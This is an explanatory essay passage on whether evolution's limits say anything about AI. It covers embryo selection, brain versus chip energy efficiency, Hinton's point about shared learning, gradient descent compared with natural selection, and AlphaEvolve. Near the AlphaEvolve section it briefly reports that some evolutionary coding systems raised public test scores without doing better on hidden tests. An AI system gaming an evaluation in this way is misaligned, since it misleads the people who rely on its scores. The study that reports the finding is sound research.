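Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated part of this effect in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which considers parents using in vitro fertilisation who choose the embryo with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 15², or 225. If genes with simple additive effects account for half of that, their variance is 112.5. Half of this genetic variance occurs between children of the same parents, which leaves 56.25 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average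 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points.

This assumes that parents can read every relevant gene perfectly. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* got an upper bound of 9 points from the share of variance that commonly measured variants could explain, about 33%. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a heritability of only 0.14, based on differences within families, which gives about 6 points by the same arithmetic.

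Shulman and Bostrom expected one round of selection to have a significant but not drastic effect on society over 50 years. Repeated rounds could do far more. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman described in 2009, technicians would grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's cells, combine them with others, and choose again without waiting for a generation to grow up. Five rounds at 11.5 IQ points each would add 57 points, nearly four standard deviations, if the gains didn't shrink. That agrees with the "several standard deviations" in the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*.

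In a hypothetical population with 10,000 variants, each with a helpful version that makes up half of all copies, each helpful copy must add 0.15 points to produce a genetic variance of 112.5. The average person has 10,000 of the 20,000 possible helpful copies. If the effects kept adding up, a person with all 20,000 would score 1,500 points above average.

An IQ of 1,600 has no meaning, because the scale only ranks people against each other. The sum behind that figure is also valid only if effects keep adding up far outside the range where they have been measured. Chicken breeders have shown that selection can push a trait well beyond its old range. Meat chickens now grow to several times the weight of 1950s birds of the same age, but they also suffer more from lameness and heart failure, because many genes that speed up growth affect other organs too. Variants that affect the brain may well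 affect other organs as well.

The answer also depends heavily on what the variants are. Suppose they are mostly harmful mutations that selection keeps rare, each with a frequency of 1%. The average person then carries 200 of them, each of which lowers their score by about 0.75 points. Someone with none would have an ordinary human brain without these defects and would score about 150 points above average, a tenth of the earlier figure.

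In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015), who founded AI Impacts, uses this possibility to warn against a common argument that AI will cross the human range of intelligence almost at once. Its proponents reason that the brains of the least and most intelligent people are nearly identical, so it must take little extra design to get from one to the other. Grace compares the human range to a yard full of rocket cars, where some do hundreds of miles an hour and some barely crawl. A slow car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes only an afternoon to mend because someone has already designed a fast car. Inventors whose own best car barely moves still have to do all of that design work.

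The warning applies to the speed of AI progress, and Grace agreed in the comments that AI far beyond human abilities was likely. The warning also weakens the genetic argument as evidence about evolution. If differences between people are mostly damage, they show how much better the existing design could work, but little about whether better designs are close by. If they are mostly common variants with mixed effects, the brain is clearly not at a local peak of intelligence, because thousands of single changes would raise intelligence, though the brain could still be at a peak of fitness.

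### The case that the brain has levelled off

The same genetic variation supports the opposing view. Breeders estimate the effect of selection by multiplying heritability by the selection differential, which is how far the average parent, counted once for each child, exceeds the population average. If people had left just 1% more surviving children for every additional 15 points of IQ, the differential would be 0.15 points. With a heritability of one half, average IQ would rise by 0.075 points a generation, or 75 points in 1,000 generations (25,000 years).

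That didn't happen. People 25,000 years ago painted caves, sewed fitted clothes and had long since reached Australia by sea. So even a 1% advantage is too much to assume, unless new harmful mutations cancelled the gains as fast as selection made them. Evolution had plenty of variation to work with and didn't use it, which suggests that greater intelligence had almost stopped leading to more children. This counts against the idea that selection was too slow, at least within the existing human design.

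The fossil record partly fits this view. Neanderthals separated from our ancestors more than half a million years ago and evolved brains about as large as ours. Two other late human species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, had less than half our brain mass, so a large brain wasn't always worth having.

Some reasons for levelling off would apply to any thinker. Parts of a larger system are farther apart, and most of its units can't connect directly to most of the others. The difficulty of many problems also grows faster than the ability to solve them. If a planner has ten options at every step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much thought. And some knowledge comes only from waiting to see what happens, as a mind a thousand times faster than ours would still have to wait just as long for a crop to ripen.

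These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns, but they don't explain why brains stopped at 1,350 cm³ in particular. The two large-brained lineages also shared a body plan, including a nearly identical birth canal, and they had to feed their children on what they could hunt and gather. Selection stops favouring larger brains when the drawbacks of a little more brain equal its benefits, both measured in surviving children. Part of the benefit may not count at all, because when one person invents a better trap, the neighbours copy it and their children eat as well as the inventor's.

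Evolution can stop enlarging the brain before it reaches a ceiling, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose a brain of size *x* brings a benefit of *b* ln *x*, so that each doubling helps by the same amount, and a disadvantage of *cx*. The net benefit is greatest at size *b*/*c*. If *c* falls to a hundredth of its value, the best size becomes a hundred times larger, although returns diminish exactly as before. The benefit rises by *b* ln 100, the same as from about 6.6 doublings. For the planner with ten options at every step, a hundred times as much thought means seeing two steps further ahead, which would decide many games of chess but make little difference to next month's weather forecast.

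## Brain tissue and computer chips

Nerve tissue carries signals slowly and needs bulky wiring, which limits how large a useful brain can grow. A machine made from another substrate, the physical material that does the computing, might avoid these limits. Today's AI runs on silicon chips, which switch about a million times faster than neurons and use far more power. Which substrate is better for thinking depends on the measure. Comparing energy efficiency also requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

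### Speed, size and memory

The table compares the brain with Rubin, an AI chip that NVIDIA is now mass-producing. The switching rate and transistor spacing are for the H100, an earlier NVIDIA chip. Most of the brain figures come from Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a blog post that analyses the brain as a physical computer. A synapse is a connection between two neurons, and a transistor is one of the billions of tiny electrical switches on a chip.

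| Quantity | Human brain | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | About 150 million metres per second |
| Switching rate | Up to about 1,000 times a second | Nearly 2 billion times a second |
| Memory | About 125,000 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Spacing | One synapse per cube 2 micrometres wide | One transistor per square 0.1 micrometres wide |
| Reliability | Synapses often fail to pass on a signal | Transistors almost never switch wrongly |
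| Exact copy of a trained system | Impossible | Routine |

The fastest nerve fibres take about a millisecond to carry a signal across the cortex. In that time, an electrical signal can travel 150 km. Signal delay therefore limits the size of a machine much less than the size of a brain, and the models that put the best brain at 2 to 2.5 times the size of ours don't apply to data centres.

Faster switching speeds up thought by much less than a million times. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, which work roughly like synapse strengths, and the chip has to fetch them from memory at every step. According to NVIDIA, its Rubin chip can read 19,200 gigabytes a second, so it needs 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. A network that fills the memory and uses every weight at each step can therefore take at most 67 steps a second. Cannell puts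 one step of processing in the brain at about 10 milliseconds, or 100 steps a second. Each synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch anything.

Engineers can partly get around this limit by spreading a network over more chips, so that each chip has less to read. This helps until communication between the chips becomes the bottleneck. They can also build networks that use only some of their weights at each step. Small networks run much faster than any brain.

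Cannell estimates that the brain has 200 trillion synapses, each storing about 5 bits. Matching that memory capacity would take about 430 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, or six of its 72-chip racks. Nobody knows whether a machine needs that much memory to think as well as a person.

### How much computing does the brain do?

The usual unit for this question is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a computer's speed is its number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain can do:

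- The mechanistic method adds up what a computer would need to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.
- The functional method takes a part whose job machines can already do, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate a maximum.
- The communication method reasons from how much information the brain moves around. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

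Cannell's figures are a simple example of the mechanistic method. If 200 trillion synapses each pass on a signal once every two seconds, and each signal counts as 1 to 10 operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allowed for more uncertainty in each of these numbers and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not enough for a computer to match the brain, and put the chance that it would need more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

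Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures. His estimates are of how much computing power would be enough with the right software. A cleverer method than the brain's might need far fewer operations. A single Rubin chip can do 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, four times Carlsmith's central figure, but finding software that can think could be much harder than building the computer.

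### Energy per operation

A brain that runs on 20 watts and does the work of 10^15 FLOP/s uses 20 / 10^15 = 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation. A full rack of the chips, including the processors and network equipment they need, does 2.88 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and NVIDIA rates its maximum power at 227 kilowatts. That is about 8 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or 40 times as much as the brain.

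The result changes completely across the range of estimates. The last column assumes that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Computing needed to match the brain | Brain's energy per operation | More efficient | Rack's electricity for one brain's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-12 J | Chip, by 2.5 times | $7 a year |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-14 J | Brain, by 40 times | $700 a year |
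| 10^17 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-16 J | Brain, by 4,000 times | $70,000 a year |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-20 J | Brain, by 40 million times | $700 million a year |

The two are equal if the brain does about 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range. The same rack does nearly nine times as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so if 4 bits are enough to match what a synapse does, the brain's lead at 10^15 FLOP/s shrinks from 40 times to about 4.5. But chips rarely reach their rated speed in use, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

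One reader of Cannell's post objected that none of this matters for the future of AI, because nobody would care how much energy a machine used if it were cleverer than the best mathematician and thought a thousand times faster. That is a good point if the energy costs $700 a year, or even $70,000, because skilled people are paid more than that. At $700 million, whether anyone could afford to run the machine would depend on its energy cost. Chips usually cost more than the electricity they use. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000.

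### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum for one part of computing, which is erasing information. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be either 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that the heat is at least

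*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith's limit method is based on this figure. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations a second, although he did not consider the argument conclusive.

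Brains and computer chips both use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, points out that multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, so the minimum is about 5 × 10^-20 joules. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses 400,000 times that much energy per operation. The Rubin rack uses 1.8 × 10^-13 joules for an 8-bit operation, which is 3.6 million times the minimum.

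### Cannell's claim about the practical limit

Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which is close to these figures. Cannell thinks this comparison is misleading because no ordinary computer could work at Landauer's limit. He gave three arguments that the brain is within about a factor of ten of what is achievable for its size.

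One reason switches need more energy than Landauer's minimum is reliability. Heat makes atoms and electrons jiggle, so a switch held in place by an energy barrier *E* flips by accident with a probability of roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*). At Landauer's minimum, that probability is one half, which makes the switch useless. A chip with 10 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second performs 10^25 switches in 12 days. Limiting it to about one error in that time takes a barrier of *kT* ln 10^25, or 58*kT*, which is 83 times Landauer's minimum.

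The brain also needs energy to calculate. Synapses handle graded signals, and random noise in the movement of charged particles blurs them. Cannell estimates that a synapse needs about 100,000 of these particles to achieve the precision of an 8-bit multiplication. For the whole brain, this adds up to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

Finally, the brain has to send signals along its fibres. Cannell treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each using at least the energy of one reliable bit as a signal passes. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. The total is at most about 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he allows for the brain.

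If Cannell is right, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains in efficiency by the time their machines are as efficient as the brain. AI could still surpass people, but better hardware would not suddenly make it far more capable.

In a reply to Cannell, critics disputed each step of the argument. They argue that a computer can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit. It can also use digital signals instead of graded ones, and the digital minimum for an 8-bit multiplication is nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure. Moving information has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

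Cannell answered that he meant ordinary computers, which lose the energy of every bit they switch, and agreed that he should have said so more often. Reversible computers, which would recover that energy, might eventually do better, but hardly anyone is working on them.

Cannell's argument about wires was less sound. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a public contest for the best technical arguments about his claims, which four critics won. One of them, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at practically the same time, so the wire doesn't copy a bit from one segment to the next. Another contestant calculated that a commercial coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had put the minimum at around 10. This shows that Cannell's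 minimum isn't a law of physics, but the cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, so small wires could still have a practical limit. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical.

### How far present chips can still improve

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the practical limit for chips without Cannell's model of wires. CMOS is the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. Ege Erdil was also one of the four winners of the contest. Their formula for the energy of one operation is

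*E* = *N* × *Q* + *N* × *C* × *L* × *V*².

Here *N* is the number of transistors that switch during the operation, and *Q* is the energy each one uses to switch. The second term is the energy for charging the wires, where *L* is the length of wire per transistor, *C* is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) per unit of length, and *V* is the voltage.

Each quantity is uncertain. For a 4-bit operation, for example, *N* could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000, and future chips might run on as little as 0.1 volts or still need 0.6. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges and got a central estimate of about 2 × 10^-16 joules for a 4-bit operation. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10^-15 joules at 16 bits. That would make chips about 200 times as efficient as the H100, although the true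 limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

If the brain does the work of 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, chips at this limit would be about 6 times as efficient as the brain with 16-bit numbers and about 90 times as efficient with 4-bit numbers. The brain therefore seems to be much closer to the practical limit of ordinary electronics than Yudkowsky's factor of a million implies, and Cannell's conclusion looks stronger than his argument about wires. If the brain does the work of 10^17 FLOP/s, even the best future chips of this kind would only just match it with 4-bit numbers.

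These chips would still be far from Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues left out several technologies that might get closer, including reversible computing, chips that calculate inside their memory as synapses do, and computing with light. Nobody has shown that any of them can replace ordinary chips on a large scale.

Progress towards the limit is fairly slow. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and at that rate a 200-fold gain takes 16 years. Much of the recent gain came from using less precise numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that a Rubin chip uses 2,300 watts. If so, it needs only about 20% less energy than the H100 for a 16-bit operation. Developers can't keep lowering the precision for long, since they are already down to 4 bits.

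This evidence gives little reason to think that the brain's hardware is a poor design stuck at a low local optimum. Computers' advantage, like that of aircraft, comes mainly from their materials and power supply.

### Sharing what many copies learn

Chips may have a larger advantage in copying. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize after decades of work on neural networks, argues that digital computers use a lot of energy to make exact copying possible. Because every chip treats each bit the same way, a network trained on one machine runs identically on another and survives if the first machine is destroyed.

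*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes an alternative closer to biology. An analogue computer could use very little power by exploiting the quirks of its circuits, as a brain presumably does. But its knowledge would work only on those circuits and would be lost when they failed. The only way to pass it on would be to train another machine to imitate the first one's answers, which is slow.

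Digital copies of a neural network can combine their knowledge directly. Thousands of copies each study different data and work out how their weights should change. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one benefits from data it never saw. Two people can't do this, because no synapse in one brain corresponds to a particular synapse in another.

Computers can share what they have learned much faster than people can. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and a Rubin chip's fastest connection can carry that in about a second. Speech at five words a second, with about 10 bits of information per word, would take 10,000 years to convey the same amount. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a good teacher omits almost everything except the useful conclusions. Hinton said in a 2025 lecture, described in the University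 of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, that digital systems are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, and that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

Averaging works only while the copies stay nearly the same. If they learn separately for long, their weights no longer correspond, much as synapses in different brains don't. Identical copies also share blind spots, so a thousand of them may be worse at catching a mistake than a thousand different people. Pooling lets a network learn from more data but doesn't help it learn more from each example. Cannell estimated that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance.

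Hinton thinks the trade has probably been worthwhile, and that large digital systems are already far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. At Carlsmith's central estimate, they use around 40 times as much energy as the brain for the same amount of computing. That extra energy is a small drawback for a system that its owners have to train only once.

### Does intelligence need a living body?

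Some writers think living things can do something no computer can, however powerful. They make two separate claims, one about consciousness and one about ability.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness, meaning having any experience at all, depends on our nature as living organisms. He disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough for it. He considers conscious AI unlikely if AI develops along current lines, but more plausible if it becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

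Several replies question whether life is special in this respect. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on which materials can support consciousness, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and unexpected abilities in very simple systems.

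A common argument on Seth's side is that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. A reader of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answered that a simulated calculator really does add. We don't know whether consciousness is more like rain or addition. Ability is easier to settle, because a machine that simulates excellent chess moves is playing excellent chess. A machine without conscious experience could still outperform people at every task, so the argument from evolution's limits doesn't depend on whether Seth is right about consciousness.

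The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that because organisms constantly build and maintain themselves, they have goals of their own and can pick out what matters without anyone defining the problem for them. An algorithm, he argues, works only within a problem that someone has already set up. If he is right, AI might remain a powerful tool that depends on people to decide what is worth doing.

But a machine can be good at reaching goals without having goals of its own. One that designs better drugs than any chemist is no less useful or dangerous because a person chose the task. Jaeger's argument is stronger for open-ended work, where much of the skill lies in noticing which problem to solve. Jaeger would still need to show that a computer can't learn this skill from examples, and today's AI systems already make many such choices during long tasks.

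In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who has perfect access to examples of human behaviour and wants to find a program that behaves in a human-like way at least slightly better than chance. They proved that no feasible method can do this in general, given a standard assumption in computer science. The result would apply to any substrate, so it isn't about biology, and they accept that human thought may itself be a form of computation.

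The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers every possible pattern of behaviour, including ones that look like noise, but real human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning system can exploit. The same caution applies to Kaznatcheev's proofs about hard fitness landscapes. Engineers also don't need to build a human-like machine to surpass people, just as they didn't need flapping wings to build aircraft.

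### What more hardware can and can't buy

Some advantages of chips grow almost in proportion to their number. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a system, hold twice as much in memory, or process twice as much data in a day and pool the results. According to Epoch AI, the record power capacity of a single data centre doubles every 10 months, much faster than efficiency, which improves by 40% a year. Developers therefore get most of their additional computing from more hardware rather than better hardware.

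Adding more chips of the same kind doesn't reduce the energy per operation or make signals travel faster. It also helps little when each step of a problem depends on the last. A hundred racks can try a hundred approaches to a proof at once, but they can't complete one long chain of reasoning a hundred times faster. They also can't speed up experiments in the outside world, although running more copies of a system allows more experiments to be planned and analysed at once.

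A hundred people can try a hundred approaches too, but each new person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while a new copy of a trained network is ready as soon as its weights have loaded. People also have to explain any discovery to the others in words.

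## Evolution and neural network training as search processes

Step 4 of the argument from evolution's limits relies on designers who plan ahead, but an automated search produces the inner workings of today's AI systems. The search starts from random numbers and improves them in small steps. Most of these steps have to reduce the error immediately, so the search might get stuck much as natural selection does.

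### Gradient descent beside mutation and selection

A large language model has billions or trillions of weights, and developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. The model's loss is a single number that measures how bad its predictions are. If we treat loss as height, training moves the model downhill on a landscape with one dimension for each weight, while natural selection moves a population uphill on a fitness landscape.

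Each step of gradient descent changes every weight *w* by

−*r* × (slope of the loss along *w*),

where *r* is a small number that sets the length of the step. The slope is how much the loss would rise if *w* increased slightly. To find it, the computer first makes predictions for a batch of examples. It then works backwards from the errors to get the slopes for all the weights at once, which takes about twice as much computing as the predictions did. Measuring the slopes by trial, one weight at a time, would take a trillion rounds of prediction for a network with a trillion weights.

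Mutations are random, so they don't follow the slope. In a space with *n* dimensions, a random step typically changes the loss only about 1/√*n* as much as a gradient step of the same length. With a trillion weights, that is about a millionth as much, and half the time the random step would make the loss worse.

| | Gradient descent | Mutation and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Information used at each step | The slope of the loss for every weight | How many offspring each variant leaves |
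| What changes | Every weight, slightly | About 70 new mutations in each human baby, and how common thousands of older variants are |
| Time per step | Seconds | Twenty minutes (fast bacteria) to decades |
| What the process requires | A loss that changes smoothly with the weights | Inherited differences that affect reproduction |

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) took roughly 100,000 training steps, and our ancestors' brains tripled in size over about as many generations. The number of steps is therefore not the main difference between evolution and neural network training.

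Selection in a sexual population is also more directed than the comparison with random steps suggests. In each generation, it makes thousands of existing variants slightly more or less common, broadly in the direction that raises average fitness. But all these changes depend on how many surviving children each individual has, which is also affected by luck, so the signal for any one variant is faint.

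Gradient descent, like natural selection, is guided only by local information. The slope shows only how small changes to the current weights affect performance, so a valley of worse designs between two good ones would obstruct both processes. Changing every weight at once doesn't help if all the small changes available make the network worse.

### Why poor local minima were a smaller problem than researchers feared

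For decades, many researchers expected large networks to get stuck at poor local minima, the equivalent of low fitness peaks. In the 2010s, theory and experiment gave them reasons to worry less. The first reason is Fisher's point about landscapes with many dimensions. A flat spot is a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction. If the loss were equally likely to rise or fall in each of *n* independent directions, the chance of it rising in all of them would be 1 in 2^*n*. Nearly all flat spots would then be saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

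The directions aren't really independent, but in 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues made a similar argument using results from the physics of random landscapes. They argued that flat spots with a high loss are almost always saddle points, and that most true minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Training could then stop at any of a huge number of minima with a loss only slightly above the lowest.

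A network with two weights illustrates this. It multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and its output should equal its input, so the loss is (*ab* − 1)². At *a* = *b* = 0, the loss is 1 and the slope is zero. Changing either weight alone doesn't change the loss. Raising both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.98, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 1.02, so *a* = *b* = 0 is a saddle point. Starting from 0.1, each step with *r* = 0.1 increases both weights by about 20%, so progress is slow at first and then speeds up.

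The example also has more weights than it needs, since one would be enough, so its perfect solutions form a curve (*ab* = 1) instead of a single point. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains that developers similarly give networks far more weights than the task requires, because the extra weights give a network stuck on a plateau more ways to leave it. Different RNA sequences that fold into the same shape help evolving populations in a similar way.

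The theory of the 2010s dealt with simplified networks, and nobody has proved that it holds for today's language models. It also concerns only the best weights for one architecture (the layout of the network) and one dataset. A different architecture might be much better, but gradient descent on the weights would never find it.

### Where training still fails

In 2015 researchers at Microsoft found that a network with 56 layers had a higher loss on its training data than one with 20. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if 20 of its layers had been the same and the rest had passed their input on unchanged, but gradient descent didn't find that solution. The researchers then changed the loss landscape rather than the search method by adding connections that skip layers, and much deeper networks trained well.

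The slope that gradient descent follows is nearly useless on some problems. Suppose a network has to report whether an odd number of switches in a hidden subset are on. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the slope is almost the same whichever switches are in the subset, so following it doesn't help find them. A student who knows some algebra can solve the problem from a few examples. Selection would do no better than gradient descent here, because a nearly correct guess scores no better than a bad one.

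Networks also tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones. Erden describes how networks keep both if developers mix old examples with the new, so his claim in the same essay that current methods are "completely incapable" of adding new knowledge without destroying the old is too strong. But this remedy requires storing and reusing the old data, and Erden doubts that it would work for a robot that meets millions of different situations.

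### Where foresight enters

People choose a neural network's architecture, training data and objective. They can also predict the result of a training run before paying for it. The AI researcher Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that OpenAI tuned its methods on small models before training GPT-4. It predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Evolution has no way to test a new body plan on a small animal and apply the results to a much larger one.

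Developers can also return a model to an earlier state. When Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. Developers can also discard the weights and start the next model from random numbers, so a poor arrangement of weights need not persist as the giraffe's nerve has.

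Starting over with a new architecture is harder than retraining the weights. Most language models still use the transformer, an architecture from 2017, and engineers have spent years adapting chips and software to it. A better architecture might do worse at first because nobody has built the tools for it. AI companies could therefore be at a local optimum too, but unlike a species, a company can pay for several bad years if it expects a better product at the end.

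### AlphaEvolve: evolution with a language model inside

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines evolutionary search with much of what a human programmer knows. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user supplies a simple working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that gives any version a score. The system then repeats four steps:

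1. It takes a good program from its database, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It shows them and their scores to a language model, which suggests changes.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It adds the new program to the database.

The language model's edits replace random mutations. These edits usually make sense as code, and a single one can change several interdependent parts. The database borrows from methods that keep programs in separate groups, called islands. This resembles Wright's idea that small local groups help a species escape a low peak.

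AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Some earlier methods also needed fewer than 49, but they couldn't be used as building blocks for multiplying larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method can, and it also works for complex numbers. Multiplying 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels of these blocks, so AlphaEvolve's method uses 1 − (48/49)^5, or about 10%, fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

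Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. At Google, AlphaEvolve found a way to assign jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and it cut the training time of Gemini, the language model it runs on, by 1%. When the team removed the evolutionary part and always gave the language model the same starting program, the results were clearly worse.

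Part of the success comes from choosing a better landscape. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) gives the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four. Adding and removing links one at a time leads to countless messy local optima. AlphaEvolve can instead search among programs that build networks. The best network has a short description and most of the messy ones probably don't, so a search among short programs tends to avoid the messy ones.

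For most of their 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that themselves search for an answer. One slow request to the language model could then start a quick search through millions of candidates. They found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when the score doesn't improve smoothly on the way to a good answer. They also found that adding a weaker language model could work better than using only the strongest ones, perhaps because its odd suggestions increase variety.

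A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error and a model for managing power grids that found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Some newer systems also change the language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, with TTT-Discover, which adapts them to the problem.

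It is less clear how much of this is due to evolution. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems, each 100 rounds long. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The best program was usually four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the search led to dead ends.

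The team then used a standard tuning method to adjust the numerical settings of 15 programs from the middle of runs, in 24 trials. For 13 of them, this matched or beat the run's final result. Much of the later "evolution" had apparently been adjusting such settings. These runs were short, so AlphaEvolve's long runs may do better.

Gideoni and Risi (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that simple methods performed about as well as elaborate ones on mathematical bounds when both had the same search space. The choice of space mattered far more than the choice of method. People still do much of the choosing, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes software that helps AlphaEvolve's users refine their goals as results come in. This supports step 4 of the argument, because foresight helped most in deciding where to search. But foresight helps only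 where someone can write an evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues found that on programming-contest problems, two of the four systems often raised the public score without doing better on the hidden tests.

### What it would take to replay evolution

If other approaches failed, engineers could in principle copy evolution by simulating animals until intelligent ones appeared. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computing that would take. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

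The estimate multiplies the time since neurons evolved by the computation all nervous systems do per second. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For most of that time the typical ancestor was tiny, so Cotra used nematode worms as a model. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, and each one's nervous system does the equivalent of perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, which makes 10^25 FLOP/s in total. (All human brains together do slightly less, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s.) Multiplying this total by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

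The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4 (2025), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers often keep such figures secret, but Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Cotra's estimate | FLOP | Compared with a large run of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^24 | 2,500 times less |
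| Training a network of roughly the brain's size, by the trends of 2020 | 10^31 to 10^38 | 4,000 to 40 billion times more |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 40 trillion times more |

At fivefold growth, developers would reach 10^41 in about 19 years, but they can't sustain that rate. With today's chips, a run of that size would use more energy than humanity now uses in 100 million years.

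Cotra treated the figure as a cautious upper estimate and gave a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more. Engineers could use smaller populations than nature did, and they could test directly for intelligence, whereas in nature a clever animal may still die in a flood.

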